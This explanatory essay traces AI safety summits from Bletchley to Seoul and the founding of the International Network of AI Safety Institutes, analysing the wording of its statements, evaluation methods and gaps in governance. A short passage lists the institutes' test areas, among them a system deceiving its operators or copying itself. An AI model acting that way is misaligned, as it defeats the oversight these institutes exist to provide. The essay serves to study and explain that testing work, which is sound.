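# From the Seoul Statement of Intent to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

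## AI summits and government testing institutes before May 2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) is a group of government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and compare their methods and results. Ten countries and the European Union declared in Seoul in May 2024 that they wanted to build it, and governments launched it in San Francisco that November. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Most of its member bodies are AI safety institutes, which are government-backed technical organisations that study and test advanced AI systems, in most cases without any power to regulate them. The oldest two, in the United Kingdom and the United States, were created within days of a summit that the UK government held in November 2023. Much of what the Network later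 set out to do first appeared in a short statement from the second day of that summit.

### The Bletchley Park summit and its testing statement

The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), its purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI". The term means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, plus narrower systems that could do comparable harm. On the first day, the attending countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. By the UK AI Safety Institute's count, 28 countries signed it, including China.

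A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the European Union, but not China. Ten companies also took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

In the statement, governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test the frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. The tests should look for capabilities that could threaten national security, public safety or society. Governments also planned to invest in public testing capacity and to share results with other countries in which a model would be deployed, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". They would explore staff exchanges, arrange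 joint research, and work towards shared testing methods and, "in due course", shared standards.

A UK government press release presented this as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies. That is fair in principle, but governments only "plan" to do these things, "depending on their circumstances", and developers remain responsible for devising and running their own safety tests. The text does not oblige any company to hand over a model. The work was also unevenly divided between governments, because external testing is chiefly a matter for the country where the developer works, and eight of the ten companies on the list have their headquarters in the United States. Most of the other governments therefore had more to gain from the clause on sharing results than from any testing they could arrange at home.

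### What an AI safety institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the model for these institutes to the UK. Ministers announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, then turned it into the AI Safety Institute (the UK institute), which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The prime minister announced the institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. The government published the institute's functions on 2 November, the day of the testing statement.

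*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, states that its mission is to "minimise surprise" to Britain and the wider world from fast, unforeseen advances in AI. The institute was to test advanced systems, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. It would also house the secretariat for an international report on the state of AI safety science, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairing the writing group.

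The first tests were to cover four areas:

- "dual-use" capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons
- effects on society, including biased outputs and damage to democracy
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- loss of control, for instance a system's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

The paper put both safety and security within the institute's scope. It defined safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and security more narrowly as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks.

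The UK institute could not make or enforce rules for companies, and it could not fine them or keep a product off the market, as regulators usually can. The UK government's founding paper for the institute stated that it is "not a regulator", would not designate any system as "safe" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. A year later, the institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* still explained that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

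An institute without legal powers needs developers' consent to test their models before release. The leading companies had promised the Taskforce priority access, and ministers said they would seek the same for the institute. Araujo and colleagues argue that government status probably helped in these negotiations, because a company that refuses voluntary testing risks stricter rules later. This seems plausible, though the leverage lasts only as long as companies think a government might legislate.

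The US institute followed within days. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, analysts at the Washington think tank date Vice President Kamala Harris's announcement of it to 1 November 2023. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023), in *At the Direction of President Biden*, placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. Its tasks were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide test environments for researchers. (In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

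In the presentation *U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Kelly (2024), the institute's first director, divided its work into testing, research and voluntary guidance for developers on managing risks. Testing would begin with capabilities that could threaten national security. Kelly also said the institute believed that "safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." The institute was therefore already justifying its work partly by national security and innovation while it still had "safety" in its name.

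Japan was the third country to set up an AI safety institute. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a release from the Japanese economy ministry, dates the launch to 14 February 2024, within the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency. The institute would examine standards and methods for safety testing and work with its British and American counterparts. Its technical role was narrower than theirs. The Japan AI Safety Institute's slide presentation *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024) states that it "is not an R&D organization". Araujo and colleagues expected it to adopt tests that others had developed.

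They call these three the "first wave" of technical government bodies with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Singapore is sometimes counted with them, but its institute came slightly later. *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (Digital Trust Centre, 2024) gives the date of the designation as 22 May 2024, the day after the Seoul Statement of Intent. The government designated an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. The institute lists testing, safe model design, "content assurance" and governance as its first areas of interest.

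The European Union's AI Office has a safety unit and tests general-purpose models, but unlike the other bodies, it also enforces binding law, the EU's AI Act (Centre for Future Generations, *The AI Safety Institute Network*). A network that included it would combine one regulator with several bodies whose access to models depended on goodwill.

The budgets were just as uneven. Araujo and colleagues give $10 million for the US institute in 2024/2025 and £100 million until 2030 for the British one. The British figure looks too low, because in the founding paper £100 million is the *initial* investment in the Taskforce, and ministers promised to maintain its 2024–25 funding level each year for the rest of the decade, if the need remained. For Singapore, Araujo and colleagues give $37 million, while the Digital Trust Centre reports a grant of $50 million from October 2022. These are probably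 the same sum in US and Singapore dollars respectively.

Critics had already made three complaints about the institute model, according to Araujo and colleagues: that the institutes specialise too much and may neglect fairness or national competitiveness, that they duplicate the work of standards bodies, and that they are too close to the companies whose models they test. This closeness is hard to avoid when the companies decide who gets access to the models.

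### How the institutes test a model, and why scores differ

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, or how it behaves. The UK AI Safety Institute used several kinds. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes red-teaming, in which experts spend time with a model, probing its abilities and trying to break its safeguards. In a human uplift study, people attempt a potentially harmful task with the model's help, and researchers measure whether it gave them an advantage over existing tools such as an internet search. Automated benchmarks, the cheapest kind, are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They give a quick first reading, which can show the experts what to investigate further.

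Araujo and colleagues describe evaluations as tests that, "when passed or not, should lead to predefined actions". The UK government's own definition, which rules out a pass/fail test, better suits a body that neither certifies nor blocks models. It also explains why the institutes' early cooperation dealt much more with methods of measurement than with what to do about a bad result.

A model's benchmark score can depend on how many attempts the testers allow. Suppose a benchmark has 100 small programming tasks, each requiring the model to repair a security flaw, and the model has a 30% chance of succeeding on any attempt. Laboratory A allows one attempt per task and reports a score of about 30. Laboratory B allows three attempts and counts a task as solved if at least one succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so B reports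 a score of about 66. Both scores are valid, but A's reflects what a user gets by asking once, while B's is closer to what a patient attacker could get.

B has done a little capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do at its best. Better instructions, or a tool that lets the model run its own code and see the errors, might raise the score again. Too little elicitation can lead evaluators to underestimate a system, a problem the UK institute's founding paper calls the "evaluation-capability gap". This matters for safety testing because a low score may reflect either a harmless model or inadequate elicitation. Evaluators also have no obvious point at which to stop, because another adjustment might always raise the score.

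Grading adds another source of disagreement. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) measured whether a model complied with a harmful request, whether its answers were correct and whether it completed a task. A language model did some of the grading, and where necessary staff compared its marks with those of human graders on a sample. A laboratory with a stricter grader will report a lower score from identical answers. Teams may also handle refusals differently. If a model declines a task on safety grounds, one team may record a failure and another may rephrase the request until it gets an answer.

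Scores also vary by chance, because models usually produce their answers with some randomness. Even if both laboratories in the example allowed a single attempt and agreed on everything else, their scores would differ by ten points or more about one time in seven.

Governments knew that the methods were immature. In its account of the US institute's strategic vision of May 2024, NIST listed a lack of standardised metrics and underdeveloped testing methods among the problems to solve. The same month, the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* announced the release of Inspect, a software library for building and running tests. The government hoped it would lead to a consistent approach around the world. Common software makes it easier to repeat another team's test exactly, but testers still have to decide how many attempts to give a model and how much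 effort to put into the test.

### Agreements between pairs of governments

The most detailed agreement before Seoul was the memorandum of understanding that the UK and the US signed on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), an official summary, says the two institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model, do technical research together, explore staff exchanges, and share information. National law and contracts, presumably including those with developers, limit this information sharing. Using a publicly accessible model for the joint test seems a sensible way around the problem, since neither institute would need a company's permission to share its results with the other.

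In the accompanying UK government press release, *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024), ministers went further and described the institutes as working "seamlessly with each other". The summary includes no budget, permanent joint staff or procedure for disagreements. It does include a commitment to develop similar collaborations with other countries and to work with them on international standards for safety testing, so the two governments were already considering a wider group seven weeks before the Seoul summit.

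The EU and the US took a smaller step the same week. At a meeting of their Trade and Technology Council in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April, the European AI Office and the US institute committed to a "Dialogue". Their scientists would exchange information on topics such as benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). They did not promise to test anything together. The talks began on 11 July, after Seoul, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024).

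Other pairs of countries also cooperated. Araujo and colleagues cite a UK–Canada partnership on the science of AI safety, published on 20 May 2024. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists a "crosswalk" with the United States, which compares NIST's framework for managing AI risks with Japan's guidelines for business.

Bilateral agreements become unwieldy as more governments take part. The Bletchley testing session included eleven governments, counting the EU as one, and they would need 55 separate agreements for each to have one with every other. Even then, nothing would ensure that the shared methods in different agreements matched. This is a practical argument for a single network.

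### Statements of intent, treaties and standing bodies

Governments can choose how binding to make their agreements. In a statement of intent, they announce what they plan to do. They may suffer politically if they drop the plan, but they break no law, and a new administration can lose interest. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. It usually takes years to negotiate and often needs the approval of national parliaments. A memorandum of understanding may or may not be binding, depending on what its parties intended, and the verbs are the best clue. British officials, for instance, reserve "shall" for treaties and use "will" in memoranda that they do not intend to be binding. The summary of the UK–US memorandum repeatedly uses "intend to", so the memorandum belongs with the statements of intent.

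Whether an arrangement has a standing organisation is separate from whether it is legally binding. A standing body has staff, a budget, and rules about who belongs and who decides, so its work can continue between ministers' meetings. Japan's institute is a national example, with an executive director, a secretariat of five teams, and a monthly steering committee that reports to a council of ministries. The International Atomic Energy Agency has both a binding founding treaty and a permanent staff, including inspectors. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has a secretariat in Paris but no treaty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds its parties but has no organisation of its own.

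The statement of intent that governments adopted in Seoul on 21 May 2024 does not define specific goals or mechanisms for the institutes' collaboration, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

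## The Seoul Statement of Intent, May 2024

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, leaders met virtually and adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), or Seoul Statement. It has fewer than 500 words and three numbered paragraphs, the second divided into five parts. CSIS calls it the Network's "founding document", although the word "network" appears in it only once, in the last paragraph.

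### The signatories and the legal status of the text

Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the European Union signed the Seoul Statement of Intent. All eleven had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley Park, and they acknowledge the session's outcome in the statement's opening paragraph. China did not sign the statement. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration but declined to sign the leaders' declaration in Seoul, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy.

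A larger group met on 22 May. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, backed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). None of these five signed the Seoul Statement of Intent, though Kenya joined the Network in November, while Germany and Italy dropped out as separate members.

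Few of the eleven had an institute to connect. Apart from the first wave, and from the EU and Singapore, they had at most plans for one, as Canada and South Korea did. As late as September, the Centre for Future Generations left Australia, Germany and Italy out of its comparison in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* because they had announced so little. The lack of institutes probably explains why the governments refer to "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes", a phrase broad enough to include a ministry or a university laboratory.

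The Seoul Statement is an annex to a longer text issued the same day, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). An annex to a treaty usually shares the treaty's legal force, but the Declaration has no legal force. In the Declaration's fourth paragraph, the leaders "welcome" the annex, which is an odd verb because the same eleven governments agreed to both texts. They also "strive" to share best practices by "nurturing networks" between institutes, research programmes and other bodies, including supervisory ones. The plural "networks" allows for several groupings, and the mention of supervisory bodies accommodates the EU's AI Office.

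### What the governments "affirm", "intend" and hope for

| Paragraph | Key words | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "affirm" | The importance of cooperation; safety as a key element of responsible innovation |
| 2 | "commend" | Work to create or expand public institutions for AI safety |
| 2.1 | "acknowledge", "recognise" | The need for reliable, reproducible evidence and the benefits of coordination |
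| 2.2 | "affirm our intention" | Using shared assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report, to guide policy |
| 2.3 | "express our shared intent" | Steps towards a common scientific understanding |
| 2.4 | "may include" | Seven kinds of activity |
| 2.5 | "intend to coordinate" | Six aims |
| 3 | "articulate our shared ambition" | An international network "among key partners" |

Paragraphs 1 to 2.1 contain opinions and praise, which commit nobody to any action. The practical content begins in paragraph 2.3, where the governments express only an intent to take steps towards fostering a common understanding, partly by "endeavouring to promote" methods that are complementary and interoperable. Interoperable methods need not be identical. In the earlier example, where one laboratory gave a model one attempt per task and another gave it three, each could keep its own practice as long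 as it recorded enough for the other to compare the scores.

The seven activities are weaker still, because they are only examples of what the steps "may include". The network comes last, as an ambition.

The governments worded the Seoul Statement cautiously, even by the standards of non-binding documents. It does not contain "shall", "agree" or "agreement". The United States reserves these words for legally binding texts, as it explained in a submission to the International Law Commission, the UN body that helps develop international law. Most other states follow a similar practice. The statement also omits "will", the word Britain uses in non-binding memoranda.

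### Seven possible activities and six aims

Paragraph 2.4 contains the following activities:

1. Taking advantage of existing initiatives. The governments name none at this point, but the International AI Safety Report in paragraph 2.2 is one candidate. The Seoul Declaration adds others, including the work of the G7, the OECD and the United Nations.
2. Strengthening one another's capacity for research, testing and guidance, for instance by exchanging staff. "Mutual" may be optimistic: CSIS later put the UK institute's budget at about £50 million a year, when most other members had around $10 million.
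3. Sharing information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks, "as appropriate". This could mean anything from a one-page summary of test results to technical details that a company treats as secret.
4. Monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. The governments define neither term. If one institute counts every fraud that involves a chatbot and another counts only failures of the model itself, nobody can usefully add up their figures.
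5. Exchanging evaluations or creating them jointly, along with data sets and "associated criteria", again "where appropriate". The criteria presumably include scoring rules.
6. Establishing shared technical resources. Testing software is the simplest case, and the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot were early examples.
7. Promoting "appropriate research security practices". Research security usually means protecting research from theft and interference, especially by foreign states. An institute may hold confidential details of a model and know how to draw out its most dangerous abilities, so it is an attractive target.

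The governments used the qualifier "appropriate" for both activities that would require them to share something of their own. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) explains why they might hold back. Some test results affect national security, for example when a model can assist with cyberattacks. Details of a system's architecture, or better elicitation techniques, could help a rival country or company build more powerful systems. Companies may also refuse voluntary testing if they expect an institute to pass the results to nine or ten other governments. But an institute without access to a model can learn about the model's risks only if another institute shares its findings.

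Some information carries little of this risk. Adan and colleagues list lessons from setting up an institute, views on which models to test, testing software and definitions of an AI incident. Much other information is riskier to share than these but less risky than a full test report, and the Seoul signatories did not try to decide which of it to share. Nearly a year later, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) still described its own answer as a "tentative proposal".

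The seventh activity is also in tension with the first paragraph, where the governments base their cooperation on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". Good security restricts who can see information. An institute that tests whether AI models could help with biological weapons can't reasonably publish everything, so the text should distinguish what to share from what to restrict, but it doesn't.

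The list omits three things a reader might expect. The first is joint testing of a model. Institutes can exchange tests or write them jointly without running them together, but the UK and the US had already planned at least one joint testing exercise in their April memorandum. The governments also do not use the word "frontier", although the most capable models were the main concern at Bletchley. Finally, they praise institutions that advance safety for "commercially and publicly available" systems but do not mention testing before release. The wording "may include" does not rule out any of this. Two days later, the technology minister Saqib Bhatti told the House of Commons that the UK institute had already tested some models before release, according to *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Parallel Parliament's copy of the parliamentary record. Early access to unreleased models was central to the British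 approach, but the Seoul Statement does not show this.

In paragraph 2.5 the governments intend to coordinate in order to:

- maximise efficiency
- define priorities
- report progress
- make their outputs more scientifically rigorous
- promote the development and adoption of international standards
- speed up evidence-based approaches to AI safety

Setting priorities is a sensible aim for institutes with perhaps 20 or 30 staff each, which CSIS gives as the usual size of the more established ones. The governments did not specify who should write the progress reports, how often or for whom. If they had, the reports would be the closest thing to accountability in the text.

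The aim on standards is the most ambitious, since companies can build standards into their products and legislators can make them binding by referring to them in law. The main forum for AI standards is a joint committee of two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It is slow, typically revising standards every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024). Fort compares several groups that could work on standards for advanced AI. He rates the eleven Seoul signatories high on expertise and speed but low on legitimacy, because so many countries are absent. A globally inclusive forum rates low on expertise and speed but high on legitimacy. A third option, which brings in China, rates high on expertise and medium on speed and legitimacy.

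Fort would use different groups for different standards, leaving safety thresholds for frontier models to the like-minded countries. This is reasonable for developing standards, but the governments also want to promote adoption, and countries that had no part in writing a standard have less reason to adopt it. Courtney Lang of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recommended that the institutes bring their work on testing to the existing standards bodies, which would help with this problem but would be slower.

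### What the governments left out

The Seoul Statement does not set up a secretariat, so nobody is responsible for calling meetings or recording decisions. It provides no funding and sets no deadline for a first meeting or a list of priorities. It also has no rules on leadership or voting. CSIS concluded that the Network therefore worked without a leader by default, and that its members decided by consensus or opted in.

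Some of these gaps follow from the choice of a non-binding text. The United States explains that, in American practice, governments need a legally binding instrument to create obligations to pay the costs of cooperation, allocate intellectual property or give staff legal immunity abroad. The statement therefore could not require contributions to a common budget. Governments could still have contributed voluntarily, and one could have offered to run a small secretariat at its own expense.

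The Statement leaves membership equally open, describing possible members only as "key partners" and setting no criteria for joining. This made it easy to change the list without amending anything, but it also left excluded governments with no criterion to appeal to. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues still found no formal procedure for deciding on eligibility or anything else. They thought the Network was "better conceptualized as a gathering" of separate entities than as an entity itself.

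The text does not mention AI companies. Sixteen of them signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit, promising to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The leaders only "note" these commitments in the Seoul Declaration. Neither document gives an institute a right to test a model. In mid-May the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had criticised this dependence on company consent, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports, but the eleven governments did not take up the point. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that voluntary access also affects the design of tests, because companies have commercial reasons to care most about performance and damage to their reputation.

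The Seoul Statement does not define "AI safety". Readers can infer some of the term's meaning from the reference to Bletchley, but the governments do not name cyberattacks, biological weapons, bias or loss of control. A member could later focus on any of these risks, or drop one, without contradicting the founding text. The governments do mention innovation, affirming in the first paragraph that safety furthers it.

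### The British and American announcements

The British government described a much firmer commitment. Its press release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, refers to a "new agreement" that "has committed nations to work together to launch" a network. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he was delighted to have "got agreement today for a network". By the American convention, "agreement" is the wrong word for a non-binding text, although politicians often use it loosely.

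The change to the list of activities is more serious. The UK government's press release changed "These steps may include" to "This will include", dropped the words "as appropriate", and listed sharing information about models and monitoring incidents. Bhatti went further in the Commons on 23 May. According to Parallel Parliament, he told members that participants "will share information" about models and would also "monitor and share information about" specific harms and incidents. The governments had listed monitoring incidents as a possibility but had not mentioned sharing information about them.

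The press release has also influenced later accounts of the Network's purpose. In it, the British government writes that the network would "promote the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI". The Centre for Future Generations quotes this phrase as part of the agreement made in Seoul, and *Safer together*, an article by The Future Society on the OECD's AI website, presents it as the Network's mission. The phrase is not in the Seoul Statement. The closest wording there is about enabling "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI innovation", which has a different emphasis.

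Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made her own announcement in Washington as the summit began. The release, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, is inconsistent about whether the network had already been launched. Its title refers to a "plan", a later heading reads "Launch of International Network of AI Safety Institutes", and the text under that heading says the department and the US institute "will help launch" one. It names the institutes of the UK, Japan, Canada and Singapore as existing partners, along with the European AI Office. It does not list France, Germany, Italy or Australia, and it mentions South Korea only as the summit's host.

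Raimondo also gave the network a purpose that was not in the signatories' statement. She said cooperation with partners would ensure that "the rules of the road on AI" came from societies that uphold human rights, safety and trust. The Commerce Department expected a new phase of coordination on safety science "and governance", whereas the eleven governments had confined themselves to science. The American release also contained the day's only practical commitment, a plan for the US institute to convene its counterparts in the San Francisco area later that year.

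The Australian Government (2024) reported that several countries had announced a commitment to engage through a network and that Australia "will also join", which makes Australia sound more like a later participant than a founder.

Official descriptions differ widely, and outside accounts unsurprisingly disagree on when the Network began. Lang, for the Atlantic Council, wrote that the Statement "establishes" it. CSIS credits Raimondo with launching it in May, and *Safer together* credits the summit. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, write that the Seoul Declaration "proposed" one, which is closest to the text. The members later settled the matter by writing in their mission statement, which the Canadian government published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), that they had gathered in San Francisco on 21 November "to launch"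 the Network.

### The case for loose wording, and the case against

Eleven governments had to sign the same text, although one was represented by a regulator and several had no institute. A firm duty to share test results might have been easy for one government, legally awkward for another and meaningless for a third. Phrases such as "where appropriate" and "in line with our governance frameworks" let each sign without first changing its laws. The Centre for Future Generations observes, in what sounds like a criticism, that what the Seoul agreement means, and how each institute should work, is "very much up to the interpretation of each". That flexibility may also be why all eleven governments signed.

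A non-binding statement was also faster to conclude than a treaty. The United States holds that its president can enter into a non-binding arrangement without the approval of Congress, and the Seoul text appeared less than seven months after Bletchley. A treaty might also have made the wrong choices hard to change. Governments could hardly commit to common tests while experts still disagreed, as Lang noted for the Atlantic Council, on what red-teaming covers and on how "frontier", "advanced" and "general-purpose" models differ.

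The Statement is worded so loosely that no signatory can clearly fail to meet it. A government could take part in none of the seven activities and remain consistent with "may include". Without a date, nobody could say that the work was late. CSIS listed nine questions for members to decide in San Francisco, including some that are basic to any joint project and that the members had put off: what the Network should work on, what it should produce, by when, and who should lead it.

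This matters more when governments change. Six weeks after the summit, British voters removed the government that had co-hosted it, and the United States held an election in November. Because a loose text requires so little, a new government can easily inherit it, but can also ignore it without having to withdraw.

The Seoul Statement could have included a deadline and still been non-binding. The companies' commitments were also voluntary, yet the signatories were to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Ministers set themselves the same deadline on 22 May for proposals on risk thresholds, according to Bhatti's statement in Parallel Parliament. The eleven governments could likewise have promised, for example, a first list of priorities by the French summit, without revealing anything about a model. Vague wording on information sharing was probably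 necessary to get everyone to sign, but it is harder to see why they needed to leave out a date. Raimondo's offer to host a meeting made up for this in 2024, but the Commerce Department set out no timetable for what would come after it.

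## The launch in San Francisco, November 2024

On 18 September 2024, Raimondo and Secretary of State Blinken announced that the meeting she had planned near San Francisco would take place on 20 and 21 November. Their departments would host it as the Network's first convening, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). Members would send technical experts from their institutes, or from an "equivalent government-backed scientific office", to agree on priorities and start working together before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Raimondo called it the "first get-down-to-work meeting" after Bletchley and Seoul, according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, an Associated Press story.

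One of the few public steps between the Seoul statement and the San Francisco launch was the July dialogue between the US institute and the European AI Office. NIST reported that they repeated the Seoul ambition for a network and showed interest in watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI-generated material) and in records of where content comes from. AI-generated content then became the first of three topics for San Francisco. The others were testing foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and risk assessment for advanced systems.

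### Ten founding members, without China

The September release listed ten "initial members": Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Kenya had not signed the Seoul Statement. Germany and Italy had signed it but now took part only through the EU, as Adan and colleagues pointed out. The secretaries did not explain either change in the release.

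Membership can't have required having an institute, because CSIS found that neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said whether it would set one up, and France had only a new evaluation programme run by two research bodies. France was about to host the next summit, which may be why it kept its own seat alongside the EU's. Kenya was the only African member. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, attended the launch, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The other nine members were all wealthy, so without Kenya the group could hardly have promised to work with countries "at all levels of development".

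China stayed outside the Network. In September Raimondo had not ruled out Chinese participation, telling the Associated Press that her department was "still trying to figure out exactly who else might come in terms of scientists". She also said that every country should be able to agree to keep AI away from nuclear weapons and bioterrorism. NIST's launch fact sheet, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, said that scientists from governments outside the Network would join the meeting but did not name those governments.

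The tone in San Francisco was less welcoming to China. TIME reported that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, said in a recorded message that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road". The day before the meeting opened, a congressional commission on China had recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or beats people at every mental task. On the opening day, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that observers thought was the first to rival o1, OpenAI's "reasoning" model. The ten members were starting to agree on how to test advanced models without the Chinese government's involvement, even though China was close to building such models.

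### The mission statement

The mission statement is dated 21 November, the second day of the meeting, but the members had settled it earlier. The American fact sheet of 20 November reported that all ten had agreed to it. The text is a little over 500 words, about the length of the Seoul Statement. World leaders issued the Seoul Statement, whereas the mission statement came from the heads of "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". Officials at that level can revise a text more easily than leaders can, but they have less authority to make promises on behalf of their governments.

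In the copy published by ISED, Canada's industry department, the members describe the Network as a "forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". They call themselves technical organisations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions. The members gave the Network no decisions to make. The American hosts had larger hopes, writing in the fact sheet that the Network would let members "harmonize approaches" and that the United States hoped to use it to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". The members promised only to help drive "technical alignment" and did not mention governance.

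The members chose four priority areas "as a first step": research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Kelly had already divided the US institute's work into the first three, and she told CSIS that they should feed one another in a "virtuous" cycle. For each area, the members say what they "plan" to do and qualify it once with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

For research, the members plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced systems with outside scientists and share the "most relevant" results. They do not say who decides which results are relevant, so presumably each institute does.

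The members plan to "work towards" common best practices for testing. This work "may include" joint testing exercises and sharing the results of domestic evaluations. Three members had already run a pilot exercise on a Meta model. The European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024) gives a more distant goal, "complementary testing among network members". This suggests that institutes would divide the work and rely on each other's results, which would require much more trust than running the same test side by side.

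Guidance gets a single sentence, in which the members plan to facilitate "shared approaches such as interpreting tests of advanced systems". In most national institutes, the word means advice to developers, such as NIST's voluntary guidelines. Interpretation needs its own heading because institutes can agree on a test result but disagree on what to compare it with. Suppose two institutes run an identical test and find that a model can repair 66 of 100 security flaws. One may regard this as a warning, because a novice with the model now outperforms a novice without it. The other may find it reassuring, because a professional would have repaired 95. A shared approach would have to specify the comparison, and perhaps also the score at which an institute should alert its government.

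That would be harder than agreeing on test procedures. A finding by the EU's AI Office that a model is dangerous could lead to legal action, whereas most other members could only give advice. This may explain why the members gave interpretation as their only example of guidance.

The longest entry is on inclusion. The members plan to share information and technical tools with countries "in all regions of the world", so that more people can take part in the science of AI safety. Hong Yuen Poon, a senior official in Singapore's digital ministry, made the same case at the meeting. O'Brien and Ortutay (2024) report in *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* that he said countries needed a "helping-one-another mindset", including towards developing countries without the resources to study AI safety. The members did not offer these countries a way to join.

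Compared with the Seoul Statement, the members added some things and dropped others:

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | San Francisco, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in view | "commercially and publicly available AI systems" | "advanced AI systems" |
| Joint testing | Not listed | A possible activity |
| Sharing findings | Information about models, "as appropriate" | Research results and domestic evaluations, "as appropriate" |
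| Harms and incidents | Monitoring, as a possible step | Not listed |
| Research security | A possible step | Not listed |
| Standards | Promoting "international standards" | Supporting "interoperable principles and best practices" |
| Progress reports | An aim | Not listed |
| Other countries | Sharing benefits equitably | One of four priority areas |

The additions make the Network's work more specific. An outsider can check whether members have held a joint test, but not whether they have taken "steps toward fostering common international scientific understanding". The most important omission is incident monitoring. Adan and colleagues had suggested a standing working group on it, since institutes that only test models in a laboratory may miss harm the models cause in use. Replacing "standards" with "best practices" is less serious and possibly an improvement, because established bodies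 already write standards and the Network has no authority to. The members affirmed the Seoul Statement in their opening paragraph, so they could still take up anything they left out.

Some press coverage made the mission statement sound firmer than it is. Jackson wrote in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (2024) that it "commits" the members to collaborate and that institutes "will have to demonstrate" progress in testing by the Paris summit. The mission statement imposes no such duty, and the fact sheet mentions only a discussion of priorities and a roadmap towards Paris.

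### A joint statement on assessing risk

The members also issued a more technical text, which the European AI Office coordinated with the UK. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), they list six qualities that a good risk assessment should have:

- *Actionable*: assessors compare the risk with criteria such as thresholds, ideally set in advance, so that a given level of risk leads to particular safeguards.
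- *Transparent*: they disclose methods and results as far as safety, privacy and commercial secrecy allow.
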